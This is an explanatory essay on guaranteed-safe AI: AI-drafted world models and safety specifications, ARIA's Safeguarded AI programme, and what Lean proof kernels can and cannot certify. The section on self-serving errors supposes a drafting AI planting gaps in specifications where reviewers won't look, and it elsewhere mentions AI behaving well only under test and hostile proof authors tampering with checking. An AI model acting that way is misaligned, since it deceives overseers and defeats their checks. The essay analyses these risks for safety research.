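# AI-written world models and specifications in guaranteed-safe AI

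## What guaranteed-safe AI is and what it asks AI to write

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for using mathematical proof to make powerful AI systems safe. Under these proposals, an AI system may act only after a proof shows that it meets a written safety requirement, given a mathematical description of the world in which it will act. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Several of its seventeen authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had already published versions of the idea. David Dalrymple, the first author, also turned it into a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, and laid out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024).

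The definition has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification is a formal statement, written in the terms of the world model, of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure for showing that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Ideally the verifier produces a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a simple program can check. For narrow uses, engineers can write the world model and the specification by hand. For large or open-ended uses, under the proposals, AI systems would help write both. The drafting AI is distinct from the AI system whose safety is in question, though both may begin as copies of the same model.

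The alternative is testing, which developers mostly rely on today. They put questions to a model, or ask skilled people to provoke it into unsafe behavior, and release it if little goes wrong. The results hold for cases like the ones tested. Whether they hold for others depends on generalization, a learned system's ability to behave correctly on cases absent from its training and testing. They may not hold after a distribution shift, which is a change in the kind of cases the system meets. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. The record suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but the estimate may no longer apply if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. The researchers advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, because powerful AI will itself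 create situations without precedent. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, including ones nobody has tried, as long as the world model contains them.

### What "proved relative to a model" means

Consider an AI controller that balances an electricity grid, an application that ARIA (2024) named when it launched its programme. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When the two drift apart, the frequency of the alternating current moves away from its target, which is 50 hertz in Britain, and a large enough deviation leads to blackouts. A toy version of the two documents might read:

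- World model: each second, the frequency rises or falls in proportion to the gap between generation and demand, while demand stays within its forecast range and power stations fail at their historical rates.
- Specification: over any day, the probability that the frequency leaves the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz is below 1 in 10,000.

A verifier could then show that this controller keeps the frequency in the band, with the required probability, for every pattern of demand in the forecast range. It would not show that real demand stays in that range. The grid could still black out if thousands of homes installed solar panels whose electronics all disconnect at once when the frequency dips. The proof would remain valid because the world model has no term for these disconnections.

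Dalrymple and colleagues formally define guaranteed-safe AI in terms of a policy, a world model and a specification. A policy π is the rule the AI system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed and done so far. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. Returning a set lets the modeler leave some things open, such as where demand will fall within its range. A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, though none of these functions takes the real world itself as an input.

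The same definition does require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too much. Checking ψ(π, *m*) cannot establish that *m* meets these requirements. The adequacy of the world model is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything the guarantee depends on but the proof does not check. The match between the specification and what people actually want is also part of the trusted base. For example, a controller could keep the toy grid inside its frequency band by cutting off a district with a hospital in it, and still satisfy the specification above.

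Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for modeling error. If there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, then a policy proved to satisfy its specification over those steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any second, even a flawless proof supports only about 92 percent confidence over the 86,400 seconds in a day. To keep the risk from modeling error alone within the specification's 1 in 10,000, ε would have to be near one in a billion. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the model, since no proof inside the model can supply it. The paper replies that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge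 them. This is a fair point in favor of explicit models, but it leaves the size of ε open.

### Which parts AI writes

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will suffice for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They conclude that a machine has to learn or generate the models for those systems. One route is for a large language model to write probabilistic programs, which are code that describes uncertain processes. Another is to learn a distribution over possible models from data.

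They rank the options by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The ranking does not account for the likelihood of success, so an option at a high level may still be unlikely to succeed.

| Level | World model | Who writes and checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Nobody |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | AI learns it; humans cannot read it |
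| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | AI writes; humans test it against models they already trust |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | AI may write; human experts audit everything |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Humans or possibly AI write; a proof ties the model to physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | No model to write |

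The specification scale has eight levels and is separate, so level 3 on one scale does not correspond to level 3 on the other.

| Level | Safety specification | Who writes and checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | A pool of human judges assesses the system | Humans judge, without a formal text |
| 2 | Natural-language rules | A black-box AI interprets them |
| 3 | Formal rules for a few tractable properties | Humans write |
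| 4 | Formal logic with neural networks standing in for some concepts | AI learns what those terms mean |
| 5 | Formal specifications built from parts | AI writes; humans audit every part |
| 6 | Formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | Humans write, with great effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of all that humans might want, in all contexts | Left open |

World models that AI writes and humans audit are at level 3, and specifications produced the same way are at level 5. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model that a language model writes as a program could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it. In a level 4 specification, a human may write the sentence "no person is harmed" while a trained network classifies physical states as harmful or not. "Harmed" is then a learned predicate, and its correctness depends on how well the network generalizes.

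Developers can mix levels within one system. In the grid example, how frequency responds to an imbalance is textbook physics and could come with a strong proof, while household demand depends on weather, prices and habits and would probably need a learned model. Verifiers are rated on a separate scale, from 0 to 10. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where a finite run of the verifier covers a known share of the space of possibilities.

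### From drafting AI to deployment

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis turns the framework into a workflow called the gatekeeper. The workflow adapts copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, to different jobs.

The drafting copies come first, and the thesis limits them to roughly human-level ability. One discusses risks and benefits with the people the result will affect, and proposes changes to the specification. Others talk with scientists, read research papers or analyze measurements, and propose changes to the world model. Drafting includes extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, cleaning inconsistent data and conjecturing a mathematical model from data alone. For a grid, the copies could read equipment records to work out how quickly each power station responds, and then fit a demand model to years of meter readings.

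All proposed changes go into a version control system, which software teams use to track edits, and humans review each change before it enters the shared model or specification. Dalrymple calls the audited models a "root of trust" for everything that depends on them.

Next, a training process similar to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) shapes another copy into the autonomous system, favoring versions that are easy to verify. A separate AI component then searches for a proof that this system meets the specification for every starting condition in the world model. The thesis allows the AI systems in these steps to be "potentially strongly superhuman", because a small verified checker tests the resulting certificate regardless of how the search found it. The system goes into use if the check succeeds; otherwise, the counterexamples can feed back into training.

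The thesis also calls for checks after deployment on whether incoming data still fit the world model. In a later edition, Dalrymple adds a backup policy with stronger guarantees but weaker performance, which takes over when verification of the main policy fails. That edition places the drafting work at world-model levels 2 to 4, and the lower end of that range involves less than a full human audit.

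The thesis gives one worked example of a specification. Slightly simplified, it reads:

P( some person *v* is Harmed in WorldModel(AIController, ω) and not Harmed in WorldModel(DoNothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for one possible outcome of everything uncertain, such as the weather and which machines break down. For each ω, we can imagine running the world model twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The specification requires the probability that someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second to be below 1 in 10,000.

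Comparing the two runs is a sensible way to avoid blaming the AI for harm that would have happened anyway. But a person or a drafting AI must model every term in the formula correctly, and "do nothing" is as hard to define as "harmed". If the AI controller has replaced every other means of balancing the grid, doing nothing produces a blackout. The formula then excludes anyone the blackout would have harmed, whatever the controller does to them, so a reckless controller might pass. The formula also treats harm to one person and harm to a million people as the same event, and the period its bound covers depends on how much time the model simulates. An engineer could fix each of these problems, but the fixes would add more formal text to write and read.

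### The programme's change of direction

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and divided it into three tracks: modeling languages and tools, machine learning, and applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the applications track had nine research teams across the UK by April 2025. The machine-learning track was to fund a single secure institution whose work would include building the specialized drafting AI.

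ARIA abandoned that track in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model of the previous year had exceeded expectations. A dedicated team to develop the abilities the workflow needed now seemed far less valuable, because many of those abilities would probably "come online soon by default". ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical infrastructure, and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the funding decision was made because fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

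Nora Ammann took over as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools and describes international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow as less likely than before. The programme now aims to let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified artifacts while a small human team steers and audits them. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the modeling languages under development are meant for teams of humans, and later AI systems, to write world models and specifications. In 2024, the drafting AI was to be a specially tuned model of limited ability, held by one institution. Under the new plan, it is whatever general-purpose agents the AI companies supply, and ARIA does not control how those companies train them.

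Cybersecurity is the first application, with £22 million for eight projects. It is a good place to start because software runs on rules that people can in principle write down completely. But in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real routes of attack. It therefore sets aside one week in every eight for an independent team to try to break what the others have verified. The call excludes attacks that work by deceiving staff or compromising suppliers. ARIA cites an estimate that the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

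Ammann leaves power grids for later and warns that a closed-form proof of stability for a neural network running one may be out of reach. In her thesis, she expects AI-trained certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check, to replace such proofs. She also notes that as proof search improves, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She leaves open how much AI agents can help with this work, which she thinks still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The programme therefore monitors whether today's alignment methods, the techniques that make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, keep generalizing as the systems become more capable.

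## The argument that safety again depends on a learned system generalizing correctly

Developers who rely on testing have to trust that a learned system will behave in new situations as it did in the tests. Guaranteed-safe AI aims to put a proof in place of that trust. For large or open-ended uses, however, the same trust may return one step earlier, in the AI system that writes the world model and the specification. The argument runs as follows:

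1. A proof shows that a system is safe only relative to a world model and a specification.
2. For open-ended uses, an adequate world model and specification are too large or complicated for people to write.
3. A learned system therefore writes much of both.
4. People cannot check everything it writes.
5. Safety therefore depends on whether the drafting AI writes correctly about situations unlike those in its training.

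Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept the first three premises for the most complex uses. The dispute is mostly about how much people can check and what follows if they cannot check everything. A commenter on their paper on the online forum LessWrong similarly concluded that readers who doubt that developers can safely use vast amounts of AI labor for safety research should discount the proposal accordingly.

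The conclusion also assumes that errors in the unchecked part can cause harm and that nothing else, such as a measurement or a second proof, would catch them first. The degree of dependence varies too. Safety depends far less on a drafting AI that fills in one table of equipment ratings than on one that decides which causes of a blackout to include.

### Where the argument could fail

Some guarantees need no world model. For example, a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order holds whatever the list describes. But as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, without a world model a verifier can only establish facts about a system's outputs, not about their effects. Harm usually depends on those effects, so most safety guarantees need a world model.

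People can write the documents themselves for many useful jobs. The same paper lists computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted location. Engineers can also leave the hardest parts of a model open. A traffic model can allow a pedestrian to move in any way up to running speed, instead of predicting where they will walk, and the car must then be safe in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior this way because it may be impossible to build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate. The drawback is that a car that must be safe against everything a pedestrian could do may have to drive very slowly on a busy street.

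People and conventional software can also write world models. Conventional software can, for instance, extract a model from a program's source code. In one of the paper's examples, an AI translates a program from one language to another, and a person could write the world model, which consists of limits on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do.

Reading a model is easier than writing one, and automated tests can do part of the checking, but it is hard to know what to test against. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), existing metrics often assume that a correct reference model exists, and they fail where the right answer is indeterminate. A mechanical check can confirm that probabilities add up to one, but it cannot easily detect that the model omits a group of people whom the AI's actions affect. Checking is also harder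 at scale. Under Ammann's plan for fleets of agents, the work would move orders of magnitude faster than people are used to, and tools would direct auditors to the parts that matter most. People would then not read everything, and safety would depend heavily on whether selective checking finds the important errors.

An unreliable model can be used safely if an independent component checks its output. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) describes such a design. In one experiment, a language model with 12 billion parameters proposed how to charge and discharge a battery, and in 98 percent of episodes it proposed actions that broke a constraint. The system's safety guarantee holds however wrong the model is, because a small trusted component accepts only actions it can certify and can supply a safe alternative. But the model proposes only actions, not the battery's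 limits. If it also wrote the limits, the trusted component would enforce any mistakes in them. The design therefore removes the need for the model to generalize correctly in narrow domains with known constraints, but open-ended uses lack independently specified constraints to check the model's output against.

### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

Where the argument holds, the danger depends on how the AIs that draft the world models and specifications generalize. Researchers have long debated whether an AI system's capabilities generalize further than its alignment, meaning that its skills carry over to new situations better than its tendency to pursue what its developers intended. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) expects that some AI will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training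 in them. Soares calls this transition the "sharp left turn" and predicts that alignment that looked sound beforehand will fail when it happens.

The reasoning is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training pushes a system toward general competence. Nothing comparable pushes it toward one particular set of goals. Soares draws an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but when humans became able to reason abstractly, they did not adopt passing on their genes as their aim, and they invented contraception.

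*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, also argues that a model can correct false expectations more easily than bad values. Suppose training has left a model expecting the answers to logarithm problems to start with the digit 2. Failed code or a simulated bridge that behaves strangely will reveal the error, and the model can correct it. But if training has taught the model to value seeming nice and making users dependent on it, no failed calculation will expose that flaw, and the model will judge its desires by the desires it already has.

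Soares was writing about AI systems that act, and dismissed the search for provable safety guarantees as "silly", but the claim also has a consequence for an AI that drafts world models and specifications. Measurements can refute a world model. If the drafting AI misjudges how quickly a power station responds, the grid's frequency records will differ from the model's predictions. But those records can't show that a specification is wrong to permit cutting off a hospital. If Soares is right, more capable drafting AIs should produce better world models without necessarily producing better specifications.

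Training on formal proofs could widen this gap. In the 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple noted that a proof checker gives AI companies a training signal that is hard to cheat, since a proof must cover every case. That signal rewards a model for proving that a system meets a specification, but not for choosing the right specification. World models have another weakness, because they can be corrected only against what people have observed. For example, the records contain no data on a mass disconnection of solar panels until one happens.

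Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, on the grounds that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about and that language models already judge ethical situations about as well as people do, at least on the surface. An AI can also assume that an outcome is bad when it is unsure. This is encouraging for GS AI, since writing a specification is closer to judging than to acting. But Millidge accepts that a system optimizing directly against a learned judge may find weaknesses in it. Searching for a controller that satisfies a specification is this kind of optimization. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is a strong planner. They base this on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

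Steven Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that the two camps partly assume different amounts of supervision. People can give feedback on an AI system's new ideas if they review each one as it is produced, but a system that develops its ideas alone over long periods may reach options and concepts that its training never covered. Byrnes leans toward pessimism, partly because an AI that could multiply researchers' output tenfold would probably need that autonomy. The 2024 gatekeeper workflow is near the supervised end, since humans review every change, while a large fleet of agents under a small team is further from it.

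Direct evidence is limited. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results from a training stage that uses documents meant to shape a model's alignment. The documents had an effect on tests similar to the training material, but the effect faded on less similar tests. On more realistic chat and agent tests, one model scored about the same whether it was trained on aligned or misaligned documents. These results are a setback for one method, and they do not compare alignment with capabilities. It is also unclear whether an AI's values affect the specifications it drafts.

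### Honest errors, shared blind spots and self-serving errors

A drafting AI can go wrong for different reasons, and a check that works well against one may be useless against another.

The simplest case is an unintentional error on an unfamiliar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in new situations. For example, a drafting AI might learn mostly from studies of grids with heavy spinning turbines, whose momentum slows changes in frequency. It might then assume that frequency changes just as slowly on a grid that runs mainly on solar power, where it can change faster. Fresh measurements or a rival model would have a good chance of exposing the mistake, because it isn't designed to evade such checks.

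One proposed safeguard is to keep many candidate models and weight each by how well it explains the data. The candidates should then disagree about unfamiliar cases, revealing the uncertainty. The exact calculation usually requires too much computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximations, including one in which a neural network learns to propose the candidates. More computation should bring the approximation closer to the exact answer, but until it reaches that answer, the safeguard relies partly on another learned system.

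Blind spots shared with the reviewers are harder to find. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are independent, all three will overlook only one error in a thousand. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, together they will overlook about one in twenty, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would barely help.

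AI reviewers appear to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model grading another model tended to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family. Using reviewers from several companies may not solve this problem, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between AI judges from different providers as between those from the same provider. That study proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to err together, which requires knowing where they err.

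Models' errors may also become more alike as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, even after accounting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. These studies concern answers to test questions and judgments of which response is better, so they do not measure how often reviewers would miss the same gap in a world model. Human reviewers have different experience, but they may share blind spots with an AI that learned from the same textbooks.

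The third possibility is an error that serves the drafting AI's own aims. The AI could omit one causal pathway or define "harmed" slightly too narrowly. Spot checks are much less effective against such an error, because the AI chooses where to put it and may be able to predict where reviewers will look. The risk increases if the drafting AI and the system being verified started as copies of the same model, because both might then recognize the same gap as useful without communicating.

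Such errors can arise without elaborate scheming by the AI. The Goodfire essay notes that training on human ratings may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. An AI that learned to be agreeable might draft specifications that reviewers find easy to approve, and omit awkward cases that would have caused disagreement.

Greater capability should reduce honest errors, at least where data can expose them, but it may not reduce shared blind spots and could make self-serving errors harder to detect. A developer therefore cannot assume that a better drafting AI makes the whole process safer, even if its drafts contain fewer mistakes.

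### Does guaranteed-safe AI only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, raises this objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a talk he gave in a personal capacity. He supports formal verification as one part of a portfolio but thinks some advocates overclaim. He argues that a developer who follows the GS AI recipe has not solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because the developer must now show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer to spend that effort on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and examining why it would or would not happen.

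His example is what he describes as a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of human RNA does, so he thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine that makes only sequences on an approved list would need none of that knowledge. The experts who compile the list would still need some of it, so the problem has moved to them, but they can refuse any sequence they do not understand.

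Proponents reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and that GS AI requires them to be written down. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to support a particular specification, presumably no other method can ensure that specification either. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

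The last point is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI might rely on an accurate model encoded in its own network, in a form that nobody can read or verify against. Threat modeling also involves writing down assumptions. GS AI adds a machine-checked link between the assumptions and the conclusion, which is valuable when the reasoning is long and people would otherwise make mistakes in it, as often happens with complex software. The link adds much less when the main doubt is whether the assumptions are true, which is Hatfield-Dodds's concern about open-ended uses.

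In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann accepts part of the dependence argument, saying that the leverage gained from AI agents depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She assumes that agents can greatly improve formal-methods work "without needing to be blindly trusted", but the programme continues to review whether to count on frontier models remaining reasonably steerable through 2030.

Whether unreliable agents reduce the programme's output or its safety depends on how reviewers respond. If reviewers reject everything they cannot confirm, the programme will produce less, but what it approves may still be sound. If they check less to keep pace with the agents, the unreliability becomes a safety problem. Ammann's opposition to fully automating the writing of world models would favor the cautious outcome, but commercial users of the tools may have reasons to hurry.

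### What changes when the AI is an author

Relying on a learned system to write a world model is still different from relying on one to act. An agent's next action depends on how its network responds to a situation that may never have occurred. A written world model is correct or incorrect regardless of who wrote it, so reviewers who can check it do not need to trust the author. They can also take weeks to review it and repeat the same test, because the file does not change.

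Dalrymple and colleagues note that tests cannot easily rule out that an AI system recognizes the test environment and behaves well only there. A written specification avoids this problem because it is a fixed file and cannot detect that it is being tested. A hostile author could still include a clause that applies only in rare circumstances, but a reviewer could find it in the text.

The text may also be simpler than the agent. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues use this comparison to suggest that people may find a world model easier to understand than a capable policy, though they call it an empirical question for each domain. The physics of grid frequency can also be written down briefly, but household demand for electricity probably can't.

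Fixing the text in advance also has disadvantages. An agent that encounters something strange can sometimes stop and ask for help, but a specification has to cover the case before it arises. A mistake in a shared model also affects every system verified against it. If the grid model omits the solar disconnections, the guarantees for all the controllers that rely on it have the same gap, and a controller trained to perform well within the model may come to operate close to the conditions it omits.

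Some of what an AI contributes is a learned network rather than readable text, such as a network that computes the predicate "harmed". Developers can freeze this network, but they cannot read its definition of harm, and the controller may bring about situations that the network has never seen. For that part of the specification, safety depends on the network generalizing correctly during operation, just as it does with an acting agent.

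## What a small proof checker can and cannot vouch for

The gatekeeper workflow lets a superhuman AI search for safety proofs because a small program checks each proof it finds. Mathematicians now rely on the same arrangement. In 2026, AI systems wrote formal proofs that run to tens of millions of lines, far more than anyone could read. The things experts still had to check by hand are a good guide to what a proof checker would leave unchecked in GS AI.

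### How a small kernel removes the need to trust the prover

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. Much recent AI mathematics uses one called Lean, along with Mathlib, its main community library. Most of a proof assistant helps find proofs. Each candidate proof then goes to the kernel, a comparatively small component that contains only the rules of the logic and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. A checker for a simple logic can be a few hundred lines of code, though Lean's kernel has thousands.

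This design meets the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to output complete proofs that a simple, independent program can check. A bug in the proof search cannot establish a false theorem, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof the search returns.

Factoring is similar. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors was hard, but anyone can check the multiplication without trusting the person who supplied them.

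Checking a proof from a hostile author requires extra precautions, because Lean files can contain programs that run during checking and interfere with the kernel. The standard defense is to export the finished proof and check it separately. *Comparator*, a tool for judging Lean proofs, works this way. The person who wants the theorem proved writes a challenge file containing the statement and a placeholder for the proof, and lists the axioms (unproved starting assumptions) that the proof may use. The tool accepts a solution only if it proves that same statement from those axioms. *Comparator* can also run nanoda, a second kernel written by other programmers.

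So far, the largest test of this division of labor with a simple goal is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude proved it over eleven days in August 2026, in 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

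On the last day, after another agent found a counterexample, one of the agents reported that a lemma (an intermediate result) it had approved as a reviewer was false. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but the kernel would not have accepted it in the finished proof. A mistake in the one-line goal would have been far worse, since the kernel would have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem.

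The agents' platform also checked each theorem assuming that the theorems it relied on were true, so two theorems that relied on each other would both have passed. The final recheck therefore had to confirm that the dependencies contained no loops and that every proof matched its statement.

### Why this does not extend to models and specifications

A kernel can check proofs because the formal rules of the logic determine whether a proposed proof of a statement from a given list of axioms is valid. A computer can apply those rules without interpreting what the statement means.

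There is no formal standard for checking that a specification means what people intended, because people may never have spelled out what they want and may not all want the same thing. An engineer could write the intention down as a second formula and prove that the two are equivalent, but a person would still have to judge whether the second formula captures the intention, and adding more formulas would not remove the need for that judgment.

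The same problem applies to the claim that a world model matches the world. A modeler can prove that a simple grid model is a sound simplification of a detailed one, and might derive the detailed one from physical laws. But the claim that the most detailed model matches the actual grid still depends on measurements.

An untrusted AI therefore cannot supply a certificate that settles either claim. It can supply explanations and test results, which may be very good, but people have to weigh them, and a capable AI might make a weak case look strong. Mistakes in definitions are also harder to notice than mistakes in proofs. The kernel rejects a faulty proof step, but it treats a definition as only an abbreviation and accepts a badly chosen one without warning.

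Here is a small example in Lean, based on the toy grid. It measures frequency in thousandths of a hertz, so 50 hertz is 50,000.

```
def deviation (f : Nat) : Nat := f - 50000
def InBand (f : Nat) : Prop := deviation f ≤ 500

theorem grid_safe (f : Nat) (h : f ≤ 50500) : InBand f := by
  unfold InBand deviation
  omega
```

The first line defines how far the frequency is from its target. The second defines a frequency as in the band if it deviates by at most half a hertz. The theorem is that every frequency at or below 50.5 hertz is in the band, and the last two lines prove it by expanding the definitions and calling an automatic procedure for arithmetic.

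The proof is valid, but the specification is met by any frequency at or below 50.5 hertz, including 40 hertz, which would be disastrous. Even a controller that switched off every power station would meet the specification. The cause is `Nat`, which stands for the whole numbers from zero upward. Because `Nat` has no negative numbers, Lean defines subtraction on it to give zero whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. At 40 hertz, the formula computes 40,000 − 50,000, gets zero, and counts the frequency as exactly on target.

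Lean is working correctly here. Its convention for subtraction is standard, but the definition of deviation looks right to anyone who doesn't know that convention. In six lines of code, the theorem looks odd enough to make a reader suspicious, but a reviewer of a large project might see only that the controller keeps the frequency `InBand`. If the engineer switches to integers and takes the absolute value of the difference, the theorem becomes false and no proof of it will compile.

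Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of the opposite mistake in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean using the same whole numbers and deliberately doesn't exclude zero. This makes the statement too strong, and false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody will ever prove it.

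If a statement is too strong to be proved, the team's repeated failures give it a reason to reexamine the statement. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove, and the team may take its quick success as a good sign. This makes weakness the more dangerous mistake in a safety specification. Automated tests for triviality would catch some of these cases, for example by checking whether the specification counts a dead power grid as safe.

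### What people checked in recent AI proofs

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to check because its terms are whole numbers, addition and powers, and Mathlib already contained a human-written version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a comparator confirmed that the proved statement matches Mathlib's, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

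Buzzard also compiled the code himself. He was well placed to judge it because he holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Even a small checker can need a very large computer when the proof is long. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he could finish only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

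The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement is much longer. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and the theorem lists all the basic building blocks of the finite ones: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines, produced by its staff and dozens of AI agents in 24 days. For the proof, the machine check improved on decades of human refereeing. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned one of the classification's component theorems, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe taking a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

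The statement did not get the same scrutiny. It has to define each sporadic group, and Mathlib lacks most of those definitions. Writing the statement was a project in itself. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) defines most of the sporadic groups by listing generators and the equations they satisfy, and one wrong symbol in such a list can define a different group.

Axiom's statement takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated code. The people behind Tau Ceti own its roadmap and review changes, but they do not aim to curate its contents as Mathlib's human authors do. According to Buzzard's count on Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of the library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. As of mid-November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

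Buzzard thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. The proof would catch many possible mistakes. The theorem is that the list is complete, so if a bad definition replaced a real sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing, the statement would be false and the proof would fail. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still go through. This evidence also depends on mathematicians already having good reason to believe the classification. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a new controller is safe, so a successful proof is much weaker evidence that the specification is right.

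Some theorems have no agreed formal statement. OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists concerns the theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and part of the difficulty is defining such a theory formally. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof. On 3 November 2026, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were concentrating on whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

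In their 25 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They concluded that the hard question for a problem like this is whether the theorem proved is the one announced, since a computer settles whether the proof is valid.

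Existence theorems are especially prone to this weakness. Proving one means showing that something meets a list of conditions, and if the list is too short, the wrong thing can meet it. A safety specification is also a list of conditions, and a controller that nobody wants may still meet all of them. The Yang–Mills case ended well because the committee members knew the subject well enough to see which conditions were missing.

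Buzzard's post also covers a much larger release, the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a kernel catches. But of the 290 results that came with Lean code, he found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one case the paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, while the Lean code proves one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw a paper with a successful Lean check could easily have assumed that it did.

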